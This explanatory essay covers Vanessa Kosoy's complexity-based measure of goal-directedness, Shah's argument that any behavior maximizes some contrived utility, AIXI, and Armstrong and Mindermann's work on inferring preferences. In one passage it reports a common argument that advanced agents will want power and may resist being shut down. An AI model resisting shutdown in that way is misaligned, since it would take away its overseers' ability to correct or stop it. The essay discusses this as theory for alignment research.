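# Kosoy's measure of goal-directedness and the objection that any behavior maximizes some utility

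## Why can any behavior be described as maximizing some utility?

Goal-directedness is the property of behaving as if trying to bring something about. A chess program that wins from almost any position seems to have it, and a rock rolling downhill seems not to. AI safety researchers care about it because many of their worries concern systems that competently pursue a slightly wrong goal. A common mathematical model of such a system is the expected utility maximizer, an agent that assigns numbers to outcomes and picks the actions with the highest number on average. In *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* (late 2018), the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah argued that this model excludes no behavior, because some utility function fits anything an agent might do. Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of learning agents, accepts this "vacuity objection" and has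 proposed a score for goal-directedness that is meant to avoid it.

### Histories, policies and utilities

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) sets out the usual framework. An agent interacts with an environment in discrete steps. At each step it takes an action, such as a keystroke, and receives an observation, such as a camera image. The sequence of actions and observations so far is the history. A policy is a rule that gives the agent's action, or the probability of each action, after every possible history.

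A toy case will do for most of what follows. A device has a left button, a right button and a lamp. The agent presses a button, sees whether the lamp lights, presses a button again, and stops. That allows eight complete histories. A policy without randomness has to fix the first press, and then a second press for each of the four histories that could precede it, so there are 32 such policies. Here is one of them, picked for no reason: press left; then press right if the lamp lit, and left if it stayed dark. (If the first press had somehow been right, the second is left in either case.)

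A utility function assigns a number to each complete history, with higher numbers for better histories. Someone who wants the lamp lit might give 10 to the four histories in which it lights and 0 to the others. Since the agent can't know in advance what the lamp will do, it also needs a prior, which is its starting beliefs about how the environment responds to its actions. The expected utility of a policy is the average of the utilities, weighted by the probabilities of the histories under the prior. If the chance of a lit lamp is 70% after left and 20% after right, the expected utility is 7 for every policy that starts with left and 2 for every policy that starts with right, so an expected utility maximizer will start with left.

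### From coherence to goals

People who expect an advanced AI to fit this model usually appeal to coherence arguments. According to these arguments, an agent that does not act as an expected utility maximizer will follow strategies that are worse by its own standards. For example, suppose an agent will pay a cent to swap X for Y, another to swap Y for Z, and a third to swap Z for X. After three trades it holds what it started with and is three cents poorer, so it would certainly have done better by refusing to trade. Decision theorists call such a strategy dominated.

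People most often have in mind von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, which concerns preferences between lotteries, meaning gambles over outcomes. If those preferences satisfy a few axioms, such as transitivity (whoever prefers X to Y and Y to Z also prefers X to Z), then there is a utility function whose expected value ranks the lotteries in the same order.

*There are no coherence theorems* (2023) disputes a common argument about AI. The argument is that agents that can't be represented as maximizing expected utility are liable to pursue dominated strategies, and sufficiently advanced agents will not pursue such strategies, so we will be able to represent sufficiently advanced agents as expected utility maximizers. Authors then typically add that these agents will look goal-directed, will want power and resources, and may resist being shut down. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply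 a force for goal-directed behavior*, uses "goal-directed" to mean consistently doing whatever makes certain favored outcomes more likely, which is close to the intuitive sense that Shah relies on.

The inference is that an intelligent agent is an expected utility maximizer, and is therefore goal-directed. Shah disputes only the second step. He sets aside a separate argument for the same conclusion, that humans are particularly likely to build goal-directed agents, and addresses only the claim that we can infer goals from intelligence alone.

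### The construction

Any policy without randomness maximizes some utility function. For every history h and action a, let U(h, a) = 1 if the policy would take action a after history h, and let U(h, a) = 0 otherwise. The utility of a complete history is the sum of U over its steps. The policy earns one point at every step, and no policy can earn more than that, so the policy maximizes this sum.

For the arbitrary button policy above, the points come out like this:

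| First press | Lamp | Second press | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| left | lit | right | 1 + 1 = 2 |
| left | lit | left | 1 + 0 = 1 |
| left | dark | left | 1 + 1 = 2 |
| left | dark | right | 1 + 0 = 1 |
| right | lit or dark | left | 0 + 1 = 1 |
| right | lit or dark | right | 0 + 0 = 0 |

The policy scores 2 whether or not the lamp lights, so its expected utility is 2 under any prior. A policy that always presses left scores 1 when the lamp lights and 2 when it doesn't, which averages 1.3 under the prior used earlier. Always pressing right scores 0. Shah writes that any other policy gets less than the given one. Three other policies actually tie with it, but they differ from it only in what they would do after pressing right first, which none of them ever does.

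The recipe works for all 32 policies, sensible or not, and for any policy in a world of any size. If a policy flips coins, the recipe has to change slightly and award the point to every action the policy might take. The policy is then still optimal, though it ties with policies that always choose one of those actions. A function like U, which rewards exactly what a given policy does, is a contrived utility function. One commenter on Shah's post used an older name, the Texas Sharpshooter Utility Function, after the marksman who fires first and then paints the target around the holes.

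Shah cited Leike and colleagues for an earlier instance of the construction. They had used it for nearly the opposite purpose, to show that a reward function for well-behaved AI exists in principle. Let H be the set of histories in which the agent behaves as its user intends. If H is not empty, they argued, some reward function makes every optimal policy stay inside H. The trivial example rewards the agent every few steps if and only if its history so far belongs to H. In Shah's case, H contains only the histories that a single given policy can produce. Leike and colleagues also saw a practical problem with their trivial example. A learned reward model might lack the capacity to represent such a function, or might need an unreasonable amount of data to learn it.

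The paper's version differs from Shah's in one technical respect, which one of its authors raised in a comment on his post. In Shah's version, an agent that departs from the policy misses a point but can still earn points afterwards. Suppose that pressing left ends the run at once, while pressing right keeps it going for ten more steps. A policy that presses left scores 1. An agent that presses right instead scores 0 on that step, then does as the policy would for ten steps and finishes with 10, so the policy no longer maximizes U. The paper's version rewards membership in H, and a history that has left H never gets back in. The reward therefore stays at 0 on every step after the first deviation, and the deviating agent finishes with 0. Shah agreed, and explained that he had been assuming a world that never ends. In such a world either version works, as long as later points count for a little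 less than earlier ones so that the total stays finite.

### Histories and world states

The von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms are substantial, yet they rule out no observed behavior. Shah's explanation is that most of them are about lotteries, and an observer who knows only which action follows which history never sees the agent choose between lotteries. If the world is also deterministic, the only remaining requirement is that preferences be transitive, and the observer can always satisfy it after the fact by ranking the history the agent chose above the ones it didn't. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) likewise says that whatever an agent has done, it could have a utility function that rates that history above every other.

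I think it is fair to say on Shah's behalf that the deeper reason is how outcomes are defined. An observer can show that an agent's preferences are cyclic only by offering it the same X twice. If outcomes are whole histories, X on Monday and X on Wednesday after two trades are different outcomes, and an agent may value them differently without contradiction. An agent that pays three cents to trade its way back to X may simply like making those trades.

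If utility depends only on world states, meaning snapshots of the world at a moment, then saying that an agent maximizes a non-constant utility function does rule out some behavior. For example, suppose an agent flips a lamp's switch at every step, forever, and the utility of each step depends only on whether the lamp is lit. If lit steps are worth 5 and dark steps 3, flickering averages 4, while leaving the lamp on gives 5. Flickering is also suboptimal for any other pair of unequal values. It is optimal only if lit and dark are worth the same, in which case every other behavior is optimal too.

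Shah grants that the theorem becomes more interesting when utility is defined over states, but he sees no reason to assume that an AI system would have such a utility function. He also notes that these functions cannot capture everything people care about. For example, two states can look the same even though a broken promise led to one of them. In the comments, he also doubted that restricting utility to states would be enough. A detailed enough state can contain a record of how the world got there, so a function of states could do whatever a function of histories can. To prevent this, someone would have to limit the states by hand to the features humans find relevant.

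### What follows, and what doesn't

Three of Shah's examples show that an agent can maximize a utility function without having a goal. They are a robot that constantly twitches, an agent that always chooses the action whose name starts with the letter "A", and an agent that follows a randomly generated policy with one fixed action for each history. Each maximizes its own contrived utility function, and there is no particular way to exploit any of them, yet hardly anyone would call them goal-directed. Shah finds it hard even to say that the twitching robot has preferences someone could exploit.

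One could reply that these agents are stupid, while the worry was about superintelligent ones. Shah answers that a twitching robot could in principle contain an excellent model of the world, including how to predict and change the future, without that model influencing what the robot does. He agrees "wholeheartedly" that nobody would build such a robot, but notes that this argument now relies on facts about what people would build, not on coherence.

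*Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* (2019), a reply to the post under its earlier title, reduces the argument to two premises, that any behavior maximizes some utility function and that not all behaviors are goal-directed. It follows that maximizing some utility function does not make a system goal-directed. The argument is technically sound, as the reply says, but its conclusion is narrow. Shah argues that several familiar worries about advanced AI need goals as a separate premise, not that such AI will lack goals or be safe. One is that even a slightly wrong utility function leads to catastrophe. But suppose a utility function gives 1 to some histories and 0 to the rest, and mistakenly gives 1 to a history in which Shah stubs his toe. It is slightly wrong, and nothing terrible follows. The worry makes sense for errors about a high-level concept, but utility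 functions built from such concepts are a rare special case.

Shah adds a qualification that points toward Kosoy's proposal. He would expect goal-directed behavior most of the time from an agent that maximizes the expectation of a utility function explicitly represented inside it, because such a function must be relatively simple, and simple utility functions seem to him especially likely to produce such behavior.

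The standard way to make "simple" exact is Kolmogorov complexity, written K, which is the length of the shortest program that produces an object. A million alternating zeros and ones have a low K because a one-line loop prints them, while a record of a million coin flips almost certainly has a K of about a million bits. Program length depends on the programming language, so K is defined relative to a fixed universal Turing machine, an idealized computer that can run any program. Choosing a different machine changes every K by at most a fixed amount, the length of a translator between the two. The Solomonoff prior applies the same idea to beliefs about all computable environments. Each additional bit in an environment's program halves the weight that program contributes, so a lamp that always lights gets far more weight than a lamp that follows one particular irregular schedule of a thousand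 ons and offs.

The utility functions in Shah's examples differ greatly in complexity. A program for a contrived utility function must contain the policy in some form, since checking which action earns the point recovers the policy. The function is therefore about as complex as the policy, which makes it enormously complex for the agent with the randomly generated policy. But "one point for each action that starts with A" is a very short program, so a rule that only required a simple utility function would count that agent as goal-directed. To handle both cases, Kosoy's score also includes how complex a policy must be to earn as much utility as the agent's policy does.

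### Kosoy's review

Kosoy reviewed Shah's post by January 2021. She agrees with its main point that the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem and similar theorems do not imply goal-directed behavior, and she thinks the correction matters if people believed they did. But she doubts that Eliezer Yudkowsky meant this in the writings on coherence that Shah was answering. As she reads him, Yudkowsky assumes that an agent is goal-directed and concludes that it must be an expected utility maximizer, so expected utility is the right mathematics for studying such agents. Shah's answer to objections of this kind was that readers came away believing that the theorems imply goal-directed behavior, whatever the writers intended.

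Kosoy admits that even on her own reading, knowing that goal-directed agents maximize expected utility "doesn't buy us much". Without further constraints the claim is vacuous, as Shah observed, although restricting the class of reward functions helps somewhat. She adds that the model of learning she favors doesn't even look like expected utility maximization, which she takes as a sign that the setting and assumptions of these theorems are not good enough for studying goal-directed behavior.

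Kosoy disagreed with the post about what to do next. She took Shah to be recommending that AI safety do without goal-directed systems, and she was skeptical because she thinks defending the world against a dangerous AI will probably take long-term plans that only a goal-directed system can make. Shah replied that he no longer held the view she attributed to him, if he ever had, and that people should work on both kinds of system. Kosoy thought the right response to the vacuity of expected utility was to research the setting and assumptions under which a statement about an agent's goals does constrain its behavior.

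## How does Kosoy's measure score a policy?

Kosoy's score grew out of a correspondence with Adam Shimi, another researcher interested in goal-directedness. The question behind it is how much an observer can learn from behavior alone. Suppose someone knows an agent's policy but nothing about its internal workings. Can they tell whether it is goal-directed, and what its goals are? Kosoy considered two simpler criteria first, and the reasons they fail explain most of the final definition. (She later revised the score under the name ADAM, in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023).)

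The simplest criterion is that the policy is optimal for some prior and some utility function. Every policy meets it, since Shah's construction supplies the utility function. A contrived prior can also make a policy optimal, even when the utility function is simple and sensible. For example, twitching forever is optimal for an agent that wants the world to survive and is certain that the world will end as soon as it stops twitching.

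So Kosoy tried limiting the complexity of both the utility function and the prior. Program length is defined only up to a constant, so no particular number of bits can serve as the limit. A more natural requirement is that the policy be much more complex than the two together. This fits the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, which means predicting a system by ascribing beliefs and desires to it. The stance is worth taking when it gives a much shorter description than a list of everything the system does.

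No optimal policy can meet this requirement. The phrase "the optimal policy for U and ζ" describes the policy (ζ, or zeta, is the prior), and the length of this description is K(U) + K(ζ) plus a constant for the remaining words. For example, perfect chess has a short description because the rules fit on a page and an instruction to search every continuation to the end adds little to them. Chess is difficult because no physical computer could finish that search, but Kolmogorov complexity ignores running time.

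### Charging for computation

Kosoy's remedy was to count computation as well as length. She represents a policy as a machine with finitely many internal states. At each step the machine receives an observation, moves to a new state and produces an action, possibly with some randomness. A circuit of logic gates carries out the step, and a program on a fixed universal Turing machine prints the circuit. The cost of the policy, written C, has five parts:

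| Part | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Description | length of the program |
| Computation time | size of the circuit |
| Computation space | depth of the circuit, or the logarithm of the number of internal states if that is larger |
| Precomputation time | how long the program takes to print the circuit |
| Precomputation space | how much memory the program needs to do so |

For an AI system, the precomputation corresponds roughly to training, and the computation to running the trained model. Kosoy takes the logarithm of each of the two times, multiplies each part by a weight, and adds the results. Each bit of program length has a weight of 1. She leaves the other weights open, and some may be zero.

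Because the measure uses the logarithm of running time, searching for a string adds about as much to a program's complexity as storing it. Suppose a policy requires a particular string of 20 bits. A program can contain the string, which adds 20 to its complexity. Or it can contain a test for the string and try all 2^20 candidates, about a million. The base-2 logarithm of a million is about 20, so if the weight on time is also 1, the search adds about 20 plus whatever the test adds. Without the logarithm, it would add about a million.

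### The definition

A policy π has goal-directed intelligence of at least g if there are a prior ζ and a utility function U such that every policy π′ that does at least as well as π satisfies

C(π′) ≥ D_KL(ζ0‖ζ) + C(U) + g.

"At least as well" means that π′ has at least as much expected utility as π under U and ζ. For a given goal and set of beliefs, an observer finds the simplest policy that does at least as well as π, then subtracts the complexity of the goal and beliefs from the complexity of that policy. The score is the largest such difference across all choices of goal and beliefs.

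C(U) is the cost of the utility function, which Kosoy calculates much like the cost of a policy. A program outputs one circuit that tracks the relevant features of the history and another that turns those features into a reward at each step. It also outputs a discount rate, which makes later rewards count for less. U is the discounted sum of the rewards.

The term D_KL(ζ0‖ζ) penalizes beliefs ζ that differ from a default prior ζ0. It is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure in bits of how far apart two probability distributions are, so beliefs that match ζ0 get no penalty. The default prior covers every environment a finite machine can simulate and gives each one a weight proportional to 2^−C. Kosoy wants the term to measure how complex ζ is and to exclude dogmatic priors. The divergence is infinite if ζ assigns zero probability to something that has positive probability under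 ζ0.

As written, the term excludes dogmatic priors but doesn't really measure complexity. The divergence depends on the order of the two distributions, and with ζ0 first it stays small as long as ζ includes a modest share of ζ0. For example, if a prior gives ζ0 a weight of 1/1,024 and puts the rest on a single environment, the divergence is at most 10 bits, no matter how complex that environment is. If any departure from a certain random table of actions ends in disaster in that environment, an agent that follows the table would get a high score. Reversing the order prevents this, because certainty about an environment to which ζ0 gives a weight of 2^−50 then produces a divergence of 50 bits. The example below uses the reversed order, in line with Kosoy's stated aim that nobody should be able to hide the policy in the prior.

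The score g can't be higher than C(π), because π does at least as well as itself and so is one of the policies π′. A policy with a low C(π) therefore always has a low score.

Kosoy calls a policy perfectly goal-directed if its score is infinite, meaning that no finite machine can match its expected utility. Such a policy must be optimal. If another policy had higher expected utility, a finite machine could approximate that policy closely enough to beat the original, and the original's score would be finite.

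### An example

In a made-up example, an agent types 500 zeros and ones into a machine that checks whether they solve a puzzle. Only one string does, and the agent's policy is to type it. There is no shortcut to the solution, so a program has to either store it or search for it.

The utility is 1 if the string solves the puzzle and 0 otherwise. Computing it requires a checker with complexity 100. The agent's beliefs, such as that the machine records its keystrokes in order, have complexity 50. Any policy that does as well has to type the same 500 bits. A policy that stores them has complexity of about 500, and one that searches for them has complexity of about 500 plus that of the checker. The simplest such policy therefore has complexity of about 500, and the score is about 500 − 100 − 50 = 350.

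The contrived utility function, which gives a point for every matching keystroke, has a complexity of about 500 by itself and yields a difference of zero. This doesn't lower the policy's score, because the score depends only on the best choice of goal and beliefs.

| Policy | Goal ascribed to it | Cheapest policy that does as well | Cost of the goal | Cost of the beliefs | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
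| Types the solution | solve the puzzle | 500 | 100 | 50 | 350 |
| Types the solution | type exactly these bits | 500 | 500 | 0 | 0 |
| Twitching robot | keep twitching | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Random table of 500 bits | follow the table | 500 | 500 | 0 | 0 |

The twitching robot and Shah's agent that always picks the action starting with "A" both score near zero because their policies have short descriptions. A random lookup table has a long enough description to score high in principle, but a goal that singles out the table takes about as long to describe as the table itself. A less specific goal doesn't help, because the more tables satisfy it, the shorter the description of the simplest one.

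A policy doesn't have to be optimal to score well. Suppose the agent flips a coin, types the solution on heads and gives up on tails. Any policy that does as well must type the solution at least half the time, which still takes nearly 500 bits.

The score also does not depend on how the agent got the solution. A device with the answer stored in its memory and a device that searches for it type the same bits, so they have the same policy and both score 350. Many people would say that only the searching device is trying to solve anything. A high score is therefore better evidence that a search happened somewhere, perhaps during the agent's design, than that the agent itself searches.

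### The wrapper objection

One commenter suspected that Kosoy's measure would still admit contrived utility functions. The commenter described the construction by Leike and colleagues, when applied to a policy without randomness, as a wrapper, a thin layer of code around an existing program. Because the wrapper is so short, it seems that any policy can be represented as optimizing a reward function with almost no extra code. Did Kosoy think such a small difference was enough to separate goal-directed policies from the rest?

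Kosoy replied that the overhead is very large by her standards. A policy gets a high score only if the utility function is much simpler than the policy, which would put the overhead well below zero. The wrapped function is about as complex as the policy, so the score is about zero.

The commenter then pointed out that the construction also works in reverse. A small amount of extra code recovers the policy from the wrapped reward function, so any trick that compresses the reward function also compresses the policy. The commenter asked how the policy could ever need a much longer description than the reward function. Kosoy agreed that it never does for the contrived function, but said that it can for others.

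In the puzzle, the contrived function responds to every keystroke, so a program can try both keys for each bit, keep the one that earns a reward, and find the whole solution in at most 1,000 trials. The checker responds only after all 500 bits are entered, so a program with only the checker has 2^500 candidates to search.

The commenter also wondered whether it mattered that the policy is deterministic, as it seems to in "Agents and Devices", a 2018 paper by Orseau and colleagues. According to *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024), Orseau and colleagues put a Solomonoff prior on utility functions and assume that an agent usually takes the best action but occasionally a random one. They use a system's behavior to infer the probability that it is an agent rather than "just a device". Like Kosoy's measure, this method penalizes complicated goals, but it gives a probability, while Kosoy's gives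 a number of bits with no upper limit.

### Unlimited computation

Kosoy at first believed that the score made sense only if it penalized computation, but then found that it also makes sense without the penalty. In the unbounded version, Kolmogorov complexity K replaces C, and ζ0 is the Solomonoff prior.

A description counts toward K only if a computer can carry it out, so the short description "the optimal policy for U and ζ" does not always give a policy a low K. No program can compute the Solomonoff prior, even though it consists of computable environments, so the optimal policy for it may also be uncomputable. A simple goal can therefore require a policy that no program matches, even when the beliefs add no complexity because they are exactly ζ0.

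The puzzle solver loses its score in this version because, when running time isn't penalized, a program that contains the checker and tries every string is only slightly longer than the checker. The 350 bits measured work that a fast enough computer could do, which the unbounded score leaves out because it counts only what would remain difficult with unlimited time.

### AIXI and the Legg–Hutter measure

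Kosoy compares the unbounded score with the Legg–Hutter measure of intelligence. *Universal Intelligence* (2007) turns the essential features of experts' well-known informal definitions of intelligence into a formula that applies to any machine. Under this formula, an agent's score is its expected reward summed over all computable environments, with more weight on simple ones, much as in the Solomonoff prior.

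AIXI, an idealized agent that no computer can run exactly, gets the highest possible score. It combines the Solomonoff prior with perfect planning. At each step it considers every program that could have produced its observations so far, gives shorter programs more weight, and takes the action with the highest expected total reward.

An agent must do well across a huge range of tasks to score high on the Legg–Hutter measure. As *Reply to Jebari and Lundborg on artificial superintelligence* notes, only a general agent can count as superintelligent under that definition. Kosoy's score needs only one goal, so a program that plays superb chess and does nothing else could score high. The same reply objects to measuring intelligence relative to an agent's own desires, since many desires take no planning or memory to satisfy. That objection is fair against some definitions but doesn't apply to Kosoy's,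 because if a goal is easy, some simple policy also achieves it and the score is close to zero.

The two measures also differ in how much they depend on the universal Turing machine. Changing the machine changes the bounds for prediction with the Solomonoff prior only by a constant, as with Kolmogorov complexity. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) reports that nobody knows of a similar theorem for AIXI, and describes unlucky or adversarial choices of machine that make AIXI misbehave drastically. Leike and Hutter conclude that Legg–Hutter intelligence is "entirely subjective".

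Kosoy gives the example of an AIXI that takes the same action forever because it gives substantial weight to the possibility that any other action leads to an inescapable hell. Suppose rewards run from 0 to 1 and pressing left has reliably given 0.6. Suppose also that AIXI's prior is based on a machine on which the program for "any button other than left leads to zero reward forever" is so short that it still has half the total weight. Pressing another button then has an expected reward of at most 0.5 per step, so AIXI presses left. It keeps pressing left because it never gets the evidence that would disprove that program's prediction. A system that only makes predictions would recover, since it receives the data whatever it predicts.

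Kosoy's score avoids this problem because ζ0 determines only the complexity of the agent's beliefs, not the beliefs themselves. On the bad machine, sensible beliefs are more complex than before, but only by a constant. The complexities of policies and utility functions also change by at most a constant, and therefore so does g. "Always press left" is a short program on any reasonable machine, so it can't score high there. The constant could easily be larger than 350, which makes a modest finite score hard to interpret. An infinite score stays infinite, though, so the choice of machine doesn't affect which policies are perfectly goal-directed.

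### Optimization power and the 2018 agenda

Yudkowsky's "optimization power" is closer to Kosoy's measure. It measures how small a share of possible outcomes is at least as good as the actual one, and each halving of that share adds one bit. If one outcome in 1,024 is as good or better, the agent has exerted 10 bits of optimization power.

Kosoy observes that for a fixed goal and fixed beliefs, g is essentially the same thing, with policies as the outcomes and 2^−C as their weights. In the puzzle, the policy with the lowest C that types the solution has a weight of about 2^−500, or about 500 bits. Subtracting the 150 bits for the goal and the beliefs gives g. Without that subtraction, the random table would also get 500 bits through its contrived utility function.

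When Kosoy first set out her research agenda in 2018, she wanted a different kind of definition. She described intelligence as the ability to make choices that effectively promote one's goals in an environment that is not fully known. AIXI could serve as a model of the ideal, but she listed several flaws others had found in it. One is that environments can contain traps, which are actions that do lasting damage. Suppose one of two buttons leads to heaven and the other to hell, and an agent can only learn which is which by pressing one. No agent can be sure of doing well both if the left button leads to heaven and if the right one does.

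An agent's regret is the gap between the utility it expects to get and the utility it could have expected had it known its environment from the start. AIXI has no useful guarantee on its regret because of traps. Kosoy hoped that solving such problems would lead to a guarantee that could itself define intelligence.

A guarantee of that kind would apply to the agent's actual environment, as long as that environment belongs to the class the guarantee covers. Kosoy's later score does not depend on the actual environment, because the observer can choose whatever beliefs make the policy look best. If someone unplugs the puzzle machine and the agent keeps typing the same 500 bits, it still scores 350 even though it achieves nothing.

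## What is known about the measure, and can it identify a policy's goal?

Kosoy returned to the score in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, as part of what she calls descriptive agent theory. She wants a theory that identifies which systems are agents, and of what kind, without assuming a goal in advance. AIXI describes what an ideal agent would do with a given utility function, but real agents aren't ideal, and an observer usually doesn't know their utility functions. The theory could be used to learn people's values by treating people as agents, or to study agents that nobody set out to build, such as animals, or a trained AI model that turns out to run its own search for ways to reach some goal.

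Kosoy thinks the Legg–Hutter measure is unsuitable for this because it depends heavily on the choice of universal Turing machine and assumes that reward arrives through the agent's observations. An agent that cares about something else can get a low score no matter how well it pursues that goal.

### The 2023 definition

The new version is the Algorithmic Descriptive Agency Measure, or ADAM:

g(π) = sup over U and M of [ min K(π′) − K(U, M) ]

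The minimum covers every policy π′ that has at least as much expected utility as π. "Sup" means the largest value the bracket can take, or the value it approaches if there is no largest. U is the goal, as before, and M is a universal Turing machine that represents the agent's beliefs. Each such machine has its own Solomonoff prior, because a world with a short program on one machine may need a long program on another. An observer can describe an agent as strongly expecting left presses to light the lamp by choosing a machine on which a world where they do has a very short program.

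In the earlier version, the beliefs could be any prior, and the penalty was the prior's divergence from a default. The penalty is now the length of a description of the machine M. This closes the loophole in the divergence penalty, since a prior that puts most of its weight on one complicated environment requires a machine with a long description.

K(U, M) is the length of the shortest program that prints both the goal and the machine, so anything they share counts once. In chess, the rules that define checkmate also determine how the opponent's pieces can move. Measuring the goal and the machine separately and adding the lengths would count those rules twice and lower a chess program's score by their length.

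Policies in this version are deterministic, and a utility function can be any computable function from complete histories to numbers between 0 and 1. Like the unbounded form of the earlier score, this version does not penalize running time. Kosoy calls the definition tentative because it has AIXI's other problems, which she expects will require further changes.

### What Kosoy could show

Kosoy says four properties of ADAM are easy to check. They concern AIXI, the highest score a computable policy can get, how close policies come to that score, and the choice of universal machine.

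AIXI's score is infinite if its goal is demanding enough that no program can match AIXI's expected utility, because every policy that does as well then has an infinite K. This condition fails if the utility function gives every history the same number, since every policy then ties with AIXI.

As before, a computable policy's score can't be much higher than the policy's complexity, which is now K(π). Kosoy suggests reading the score as the number of bits in the policy's description that contribute to its agency.

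Some computable policies, including arbitrarily complex ones, come close to that ceiling. One example starts with a goal and beliefs for which no program is optimal. Only finitely many policies have descriptions of a million bits or less, so one of them has the highest expected utility. Some longer program does better, since programs can approximate the optimum as closely as one likes. Any program that does at least as well as the shortest of these better programs also beats every policy in the original group, so it can't be shorter. The goal-directedness score of that shortest program is therefore at least its length minus the fixed number of bits needed to describe the goal and beliefs.

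Finally, changing the universal machine that defines K changes g by at most a constant, as it did for the earlier score.

Kosoy writes that she knows little else about the measure and lists several open problems. One concerns two variants of the definition. ADAM uses the shortest policy that does as well as the one being measured, while the first variant uses the probability that a randomly generated program does as well. This could matter when many long programs succeed and no short one does, because their probabilities add up. The second variant also averages over goals and beliefs, whereas ADAM takes the best choice. Up to a constant, ADAM and the second variant are always at least as high as the first, but Kosoy doesn't know whether all three agree. She slightly prefers ADAM because she can show that some policies come close to its ceiling.

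A table of actions chosen by a thousand coin flips almost always takes about 1,000 bits to describe, so the upper limit on a random policy's score is high. If random policies often scored high, the measure would reflect chance rather than goal-directedness. Kosoy conjectures that when a program uses random bits to produce policies, their average score is at most roughly the complexity of the program.

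Kosoy also asks how closely spaced the possible scores are, and how high a finite-state machine can score. A machine with 1,000 internal states and two possible observations needs a table of 2,000 entries. Each entry takes about 10 bits for the next state and, if there are two possible actions, 1 bit for the action, so the table takes about 22,000 bits, which limits the score. The limit grows like n log n for n states, and Kosoy doesn't know whether any machines come near it. One commenter proposed a much lower limit, based on a policy that tries all machines up to a given size and imitates the best. Kosoy pointed out that no program can carry out that comparison, because measuring performance involves the Solomonoff prior.

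### A strong optimizer with a low score

The most serious technical objection to ADAM came from a commenter who noticed that explicit optimization takes very little code. Consider a program that approximates AIXI by brute force. It contains some general planning code of length c, a utility function Û, and a number n that sets how long and how precisely it searches. Its complexity is at most about

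c + K(Û) + K(n).

A larger n gives a better optimizer, but K(n) can stay very small even when n is huge. For example, the short phrase "a tower of a thousand tens" describes a number too large to write out in digits.

Suppose the planning code takes 1,000 bits, the utility function takes 5,000, and n is only 50. If we also assume for simplicity that the beliefs come from a standard machine and add no bits, the total is 6,050. The score depends on the goal that makes the policy look best, which may not be Û.

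If the best goal takes at least 4,000 bits, the score is at most 6,050 − 4,000 = 2,050, since the program does as well as itself. If the best goal is simpler, say 3,000 bits, consider the same planning code with the same n, but aimed at this simpler goal. It presumably does at least as well on that goal as a program aimed at Û. It takes 1,000 + 3,000 + 50 = 4,050 bits, so the difference is at most 1,050. The score therefore can't exceed 2,050, or in symbols,

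g ≤ K(n) + 2c.

The optimizer scores little more than the length of some generic planning code, no matter how complex its goal Û is or how large its search is.

The argument isn't a proof, because it assumes that aiming the program at the simpler goal improves its performance on that goal, and this might be false for peculiar goals. A short program that halts only after far more than n steps might also behave differently. The commenter thought it would be disappointing if ADAM worked only because of such cases, and I agree.

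Kosoy replied that she knew of the problem and regards unbounded ADAM as only a toy model. A realistic version has to penalize computation. Her earlier cost C does this, and a search as long as the tower of tens would increase it by an astronomical amount. She would prefer to base the penalty on a "frugal" universal prior, which would favor simple hypotheses as Solomonoff's does but be practical to compute with. Finding one is an open problem in her agenda. In a later review of the agenda's progress, she reported preliminary results on related questions and praised Ali Cataltepe's work on accounting for time complexity, but listed no new results about ADAM.

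### Armstrong and Mindermann's argument

Even a perfect score for agency might not reveal what an agent wants. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018), Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann argue that behavior does not determine preferences, and that preferring simple explanations doesn't fix this.

They describe an agent by a reward function and a planner, which is a rule that turns any reward function into a policy. A rational planner produces the policy that earns the most reward, while other planners can be lazy, biased or confused. An observer sees only the resulting policy and has to work back to the pair. Suppose a customer orders tea whenever a café offers tea and coffee. At least three pairs fit:

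| Reading | What the planner does | Reward for ordering tea |
|---|---|---|
| Fully greedy | takes the action with the most immediate reward | 1 |
| Anti-rational | takes the action with the least immediate reward | −1 |
| Indifferent | orders tea whatever the rewards are | 0 |

The customer likes tea in the greedy reading, but in the anti-rational reading hates tea and always does the worst thing available. Both readings are possible for any policy π, because for the greedy reading we can contrive a function that rewards whatever π does.

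Each of these pairs is about as complex as π, since it consists of π plus a little extra code. No pair that produces π can be much simpler than π, because the pair is enough to compute π. All three pairs are therefore within a constant of the simplest possible explanation in complexity, so we can't use Occam's razor to reject them.

Armstrong and Mindermann then argue that the reading people would call correct is more complex, since it also has to specify which parts of the behavior are mistakes. This step is less secure, because the shortest program for a person's behavior might combine that person's real preferences with a flawed planner, in which case the correct reading would be as simple as any other. Even then, reversing the reward and changing the planner to pursue the reverse of whatever reward it receives would give a second reading that takes only a few extra bits and produces the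 same behavior.

### Does the score escape the argument?

Kosoy thinks goals can be ascribed from behavior. Armstrong and Mindermann count the complexity of the planner and the reward together, so every planner-reward pair has to account for the whole policy. ADAM counts only the complexity of the goal and beliefs, and subtracts it from the complexity a policy needs to do as well. For the contrived goal in the greedy reading, the difference is therefore no more than about zero, as in the puzzle example. The same is true in the indifferent reading, because every policy does equally well and a trivial one is enough.

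The anti-rational reading fails for another reason. The puzzle solver from earlier scored 350 when C was the cost. If we ascribe to it the goal of leaving the puzzle unsolved, it does as badly as possible. A policy that types only zeros does at least as well, so the solver gets no credit for that goal.

That result depends on the assumption that agents maximize. A mirror score could be based instead on the simplest policy that does *at most* as well as π. A policy that is impressive at maximizing U is equally impressive at minimizing 1 − U, which takes only a few more bits to describe than U. The solver would again score about 350, but as an agent that wants the puzzle unsolved and consistently acts against that goal. For every policy, the two scores differ by at most a constant but imply opposite goals, and behavior alone can't show which score to use.

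Assuming maximization leaves nothing out if a goal is simply what a policy is good at bringing about, because maximization is then part of the definition. The assumption is more serious when the question is what a person really wants. Suppose a smoker sincerely wants to quit but is very ingenious at getting cigarettes. If valuing cigarettes adds only a few bits to the goal and accounts for a lot of clever behavior, ADAM will favor a utility function that assigns value to them. I think the difficulty Armstrong and Mindermann raised, of separating preferences from errors, still applies here.

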